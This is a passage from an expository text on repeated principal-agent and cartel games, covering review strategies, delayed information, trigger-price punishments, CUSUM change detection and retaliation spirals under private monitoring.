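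Radner makes the margin B grow more slowly than the review length R but faster than √R. Suppose that p is 80% and the principal allows 12 fewer successes than expected in 100 periods, which is three standard deviations. If B grows in proportion to R^0.75, the margin in 10,000 periods is about 379 successes, or more than nine standard deviations, so an honest agent almost never fails the longer review. The agent also has less room to shirk, because the margin has shrunk from 12% of the periods to less than 4%. Radner proves that such reviews can bring both sides as close as they like to the efficient outcome if they are patient enough.

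The weakness of a review is that an agent who keeps score has no reason to make an effort for the rest of the review after reaching the quota or falling too far behind to pass. Radner suggests paying the agent a share of any successes above the quota and lengthening the penalty for larger shortfalls. He expects both changes to help but does not know whether they achieve the best possible result.

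His analysis also assumes that luck is independent across periods and follows the same distribution in each. It would not generally hold for an agent who learns at the start about a condition that affects every later period. A quota based on past success rates would then be too easy or too hard throughout.

Cho (1995), in *On the complexity of repeated principal agent games*, found that a simple rule with one linear score of past outcomes and one threshold can support almost everything that more complicated strategies can. This result is for a version of the game without discounting, in which the agent may have several projects.

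### Why late information can help

Faster reporting can reduce the scope for cooperation when partners' observations of each other are noisy. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter delay before information arrives. All three have the same effect when partners see each other's actions perfectly. With noisy observation, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but the other two changes make less possible when the interest rate is already small.

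The cartel example shows why delay can help. With δ at 0.99, cooperation without price wars is worth 300 points. If the firms get a report after every round, a price war still has to last three rounds to deter cheating, and cooperation is worth 274 points. Suppose instead that the firms learn prices only after every second round and start a price war only if both prices were low. Honest play sets off an alarm in 0.25% of these pairs of rounds, and cheating in one of the two rounds raises this to 2.5%. The price war then has to last 66 rounds, but cooperation is worth 289 points.

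The gain arises because one threat deters cheating in two rounds, while the firms lose profit to its false alarms only once. This works only if the firms choose their second output without knowing the first price. If they knew the first price had been high, they could cheat in the second round without risk, like Radner's agent once the quota is met.

It also requires patient firms. At the original discount factor of 0.95, the price war would have to reduce a firm's value by about 98 points, but even a permanent price war can reduce it by at most 40.

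Better information about who cheated can help more than a delay. Green and Porter's firms see only one price, which looks the same whichever firm overproduces, so they have to punish everyone. Levine and colleagues (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, prove that sufficiently patient players can come close to any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone. Their main condition is that no deviation by one player produces the same distribution of public outcomes as a deviation by another. The players can then shift future profits from the likely cheat to the others instead of losing those profits in a price war. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, find that review strategies based on private information add little under a similar condition. As players become more patient, the remaining inefficiency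 falls at the same rate with or without these strategies.

### Deterring cheating and detecting change

A cartel knows what the temptation to cheat is and chooses a trigger price that makes cheating unprofitable, whereas a CUSUM observer wants to find out whether a lasting change has happened, for whatever reason. In equilibrium, the hazard rate of cheating is zero only because the cartel raises alarms. If the cartel put that zero into the cost formula from the prisoner's dilemma example, it would conclude that it should never raise one.

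CUSUM alone would be a poor deterrent in the cartel example. Suppose the cartel uses the detector from the prisoner's dilemma example, with a threshold of ln 1,000, and counts each low price as a defection. A firm that sees the same prices can cheat whenever the detector's sum is zero and behave honestly until the sum returns to zero. It then cheats in about 28% of rounds but sets off an alarm no more than once in 700 rounds on average. Even the threat of a permanent price war would not deter it, because cheating once at zero gains 2 points and adds an expected loss of less than 0.2 points. The minimax results for CUSUM limit the damage from an attack but do not make each act of cheating unprofitable.

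The trigger price no longer deters cheating if the gain from cheating rises from 2 points to 3, because three rounds of punishment are then too few. A firm will cheat in every cooperative round, and price wars will follow half of these rounds instead of 5%. The trigger rule cannot detect that the threat has stopped working. A CUSUM detector that counts alarms in cooperative rounds would detect the change after about 8.4 such rounds, or about 18 rounds including the price wars in between.

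An observer can therefore use both a trigger and CUSUM. A trigger with a short, fixed punishment deters the other agent from giving in to temptations the observer knows about, but this deterrence requires accepting some false alarms. CUSUM, with a high threshold, checks whether punishments have become more frequent than the baseline predicts. If it raises an alarm, the observer needs a new agreement or a new baseline, since repeating the same punishment has evidently failed.

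### When punishment looks like defection

Green and Porter's price wars end on schedule because all firms see the same price. The firms start the war together, know why it started and resume cooperation in the same period. Low prices during the war do not extend it. Copies of AWESOME stay synchronised for a similar reason.

Two players who rely on private observations have no such protection. Suppose each watches the other, with the same alarm probabilities, and punishes for three rounds after an alarm. If one player has a false alarm and starts to punish, the other sees what looks like cheating, and each round of it has a 50% chance of setting off an alarm. The chance that the second player punishes in return is therefore 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. That punishment usually outlasts the first, so the first player, who has gone back to cooperating, sees what looks like unprovoked cheating.

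If players ignore new observations while they are punishing, one false alarm leads to an average of 9 rounds of conflict instead of 3. These figures exclude further false alarms during honest play. More accurate observation makes the problem worse. If each punishing round were certain to set off the other side's alarm, the conflict would never end.

The cause is a baseline that describes how a cooperative partner behaves but not how it responds to an apparent defection. An observer can correct this by comparing the partner's moves with what an honest partner would do after the observer's own recent moves. Three rounds of retaliation after a punishment would then count as normal, and a fourth would be evidence of a change. A partner could exploit this allowance by presenting a real defection as retaliation. The observer should therefore allow retaliation only for a fixed number of rounds,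 and only when its own punishment could have provoked it.

Announcing the punishment, its reason and its length also helps, if the other side has grounds to believe the announcement. A player who knows the punishment will end after three rounds can wait it out and lose less than in a longer exchange of retaliation.
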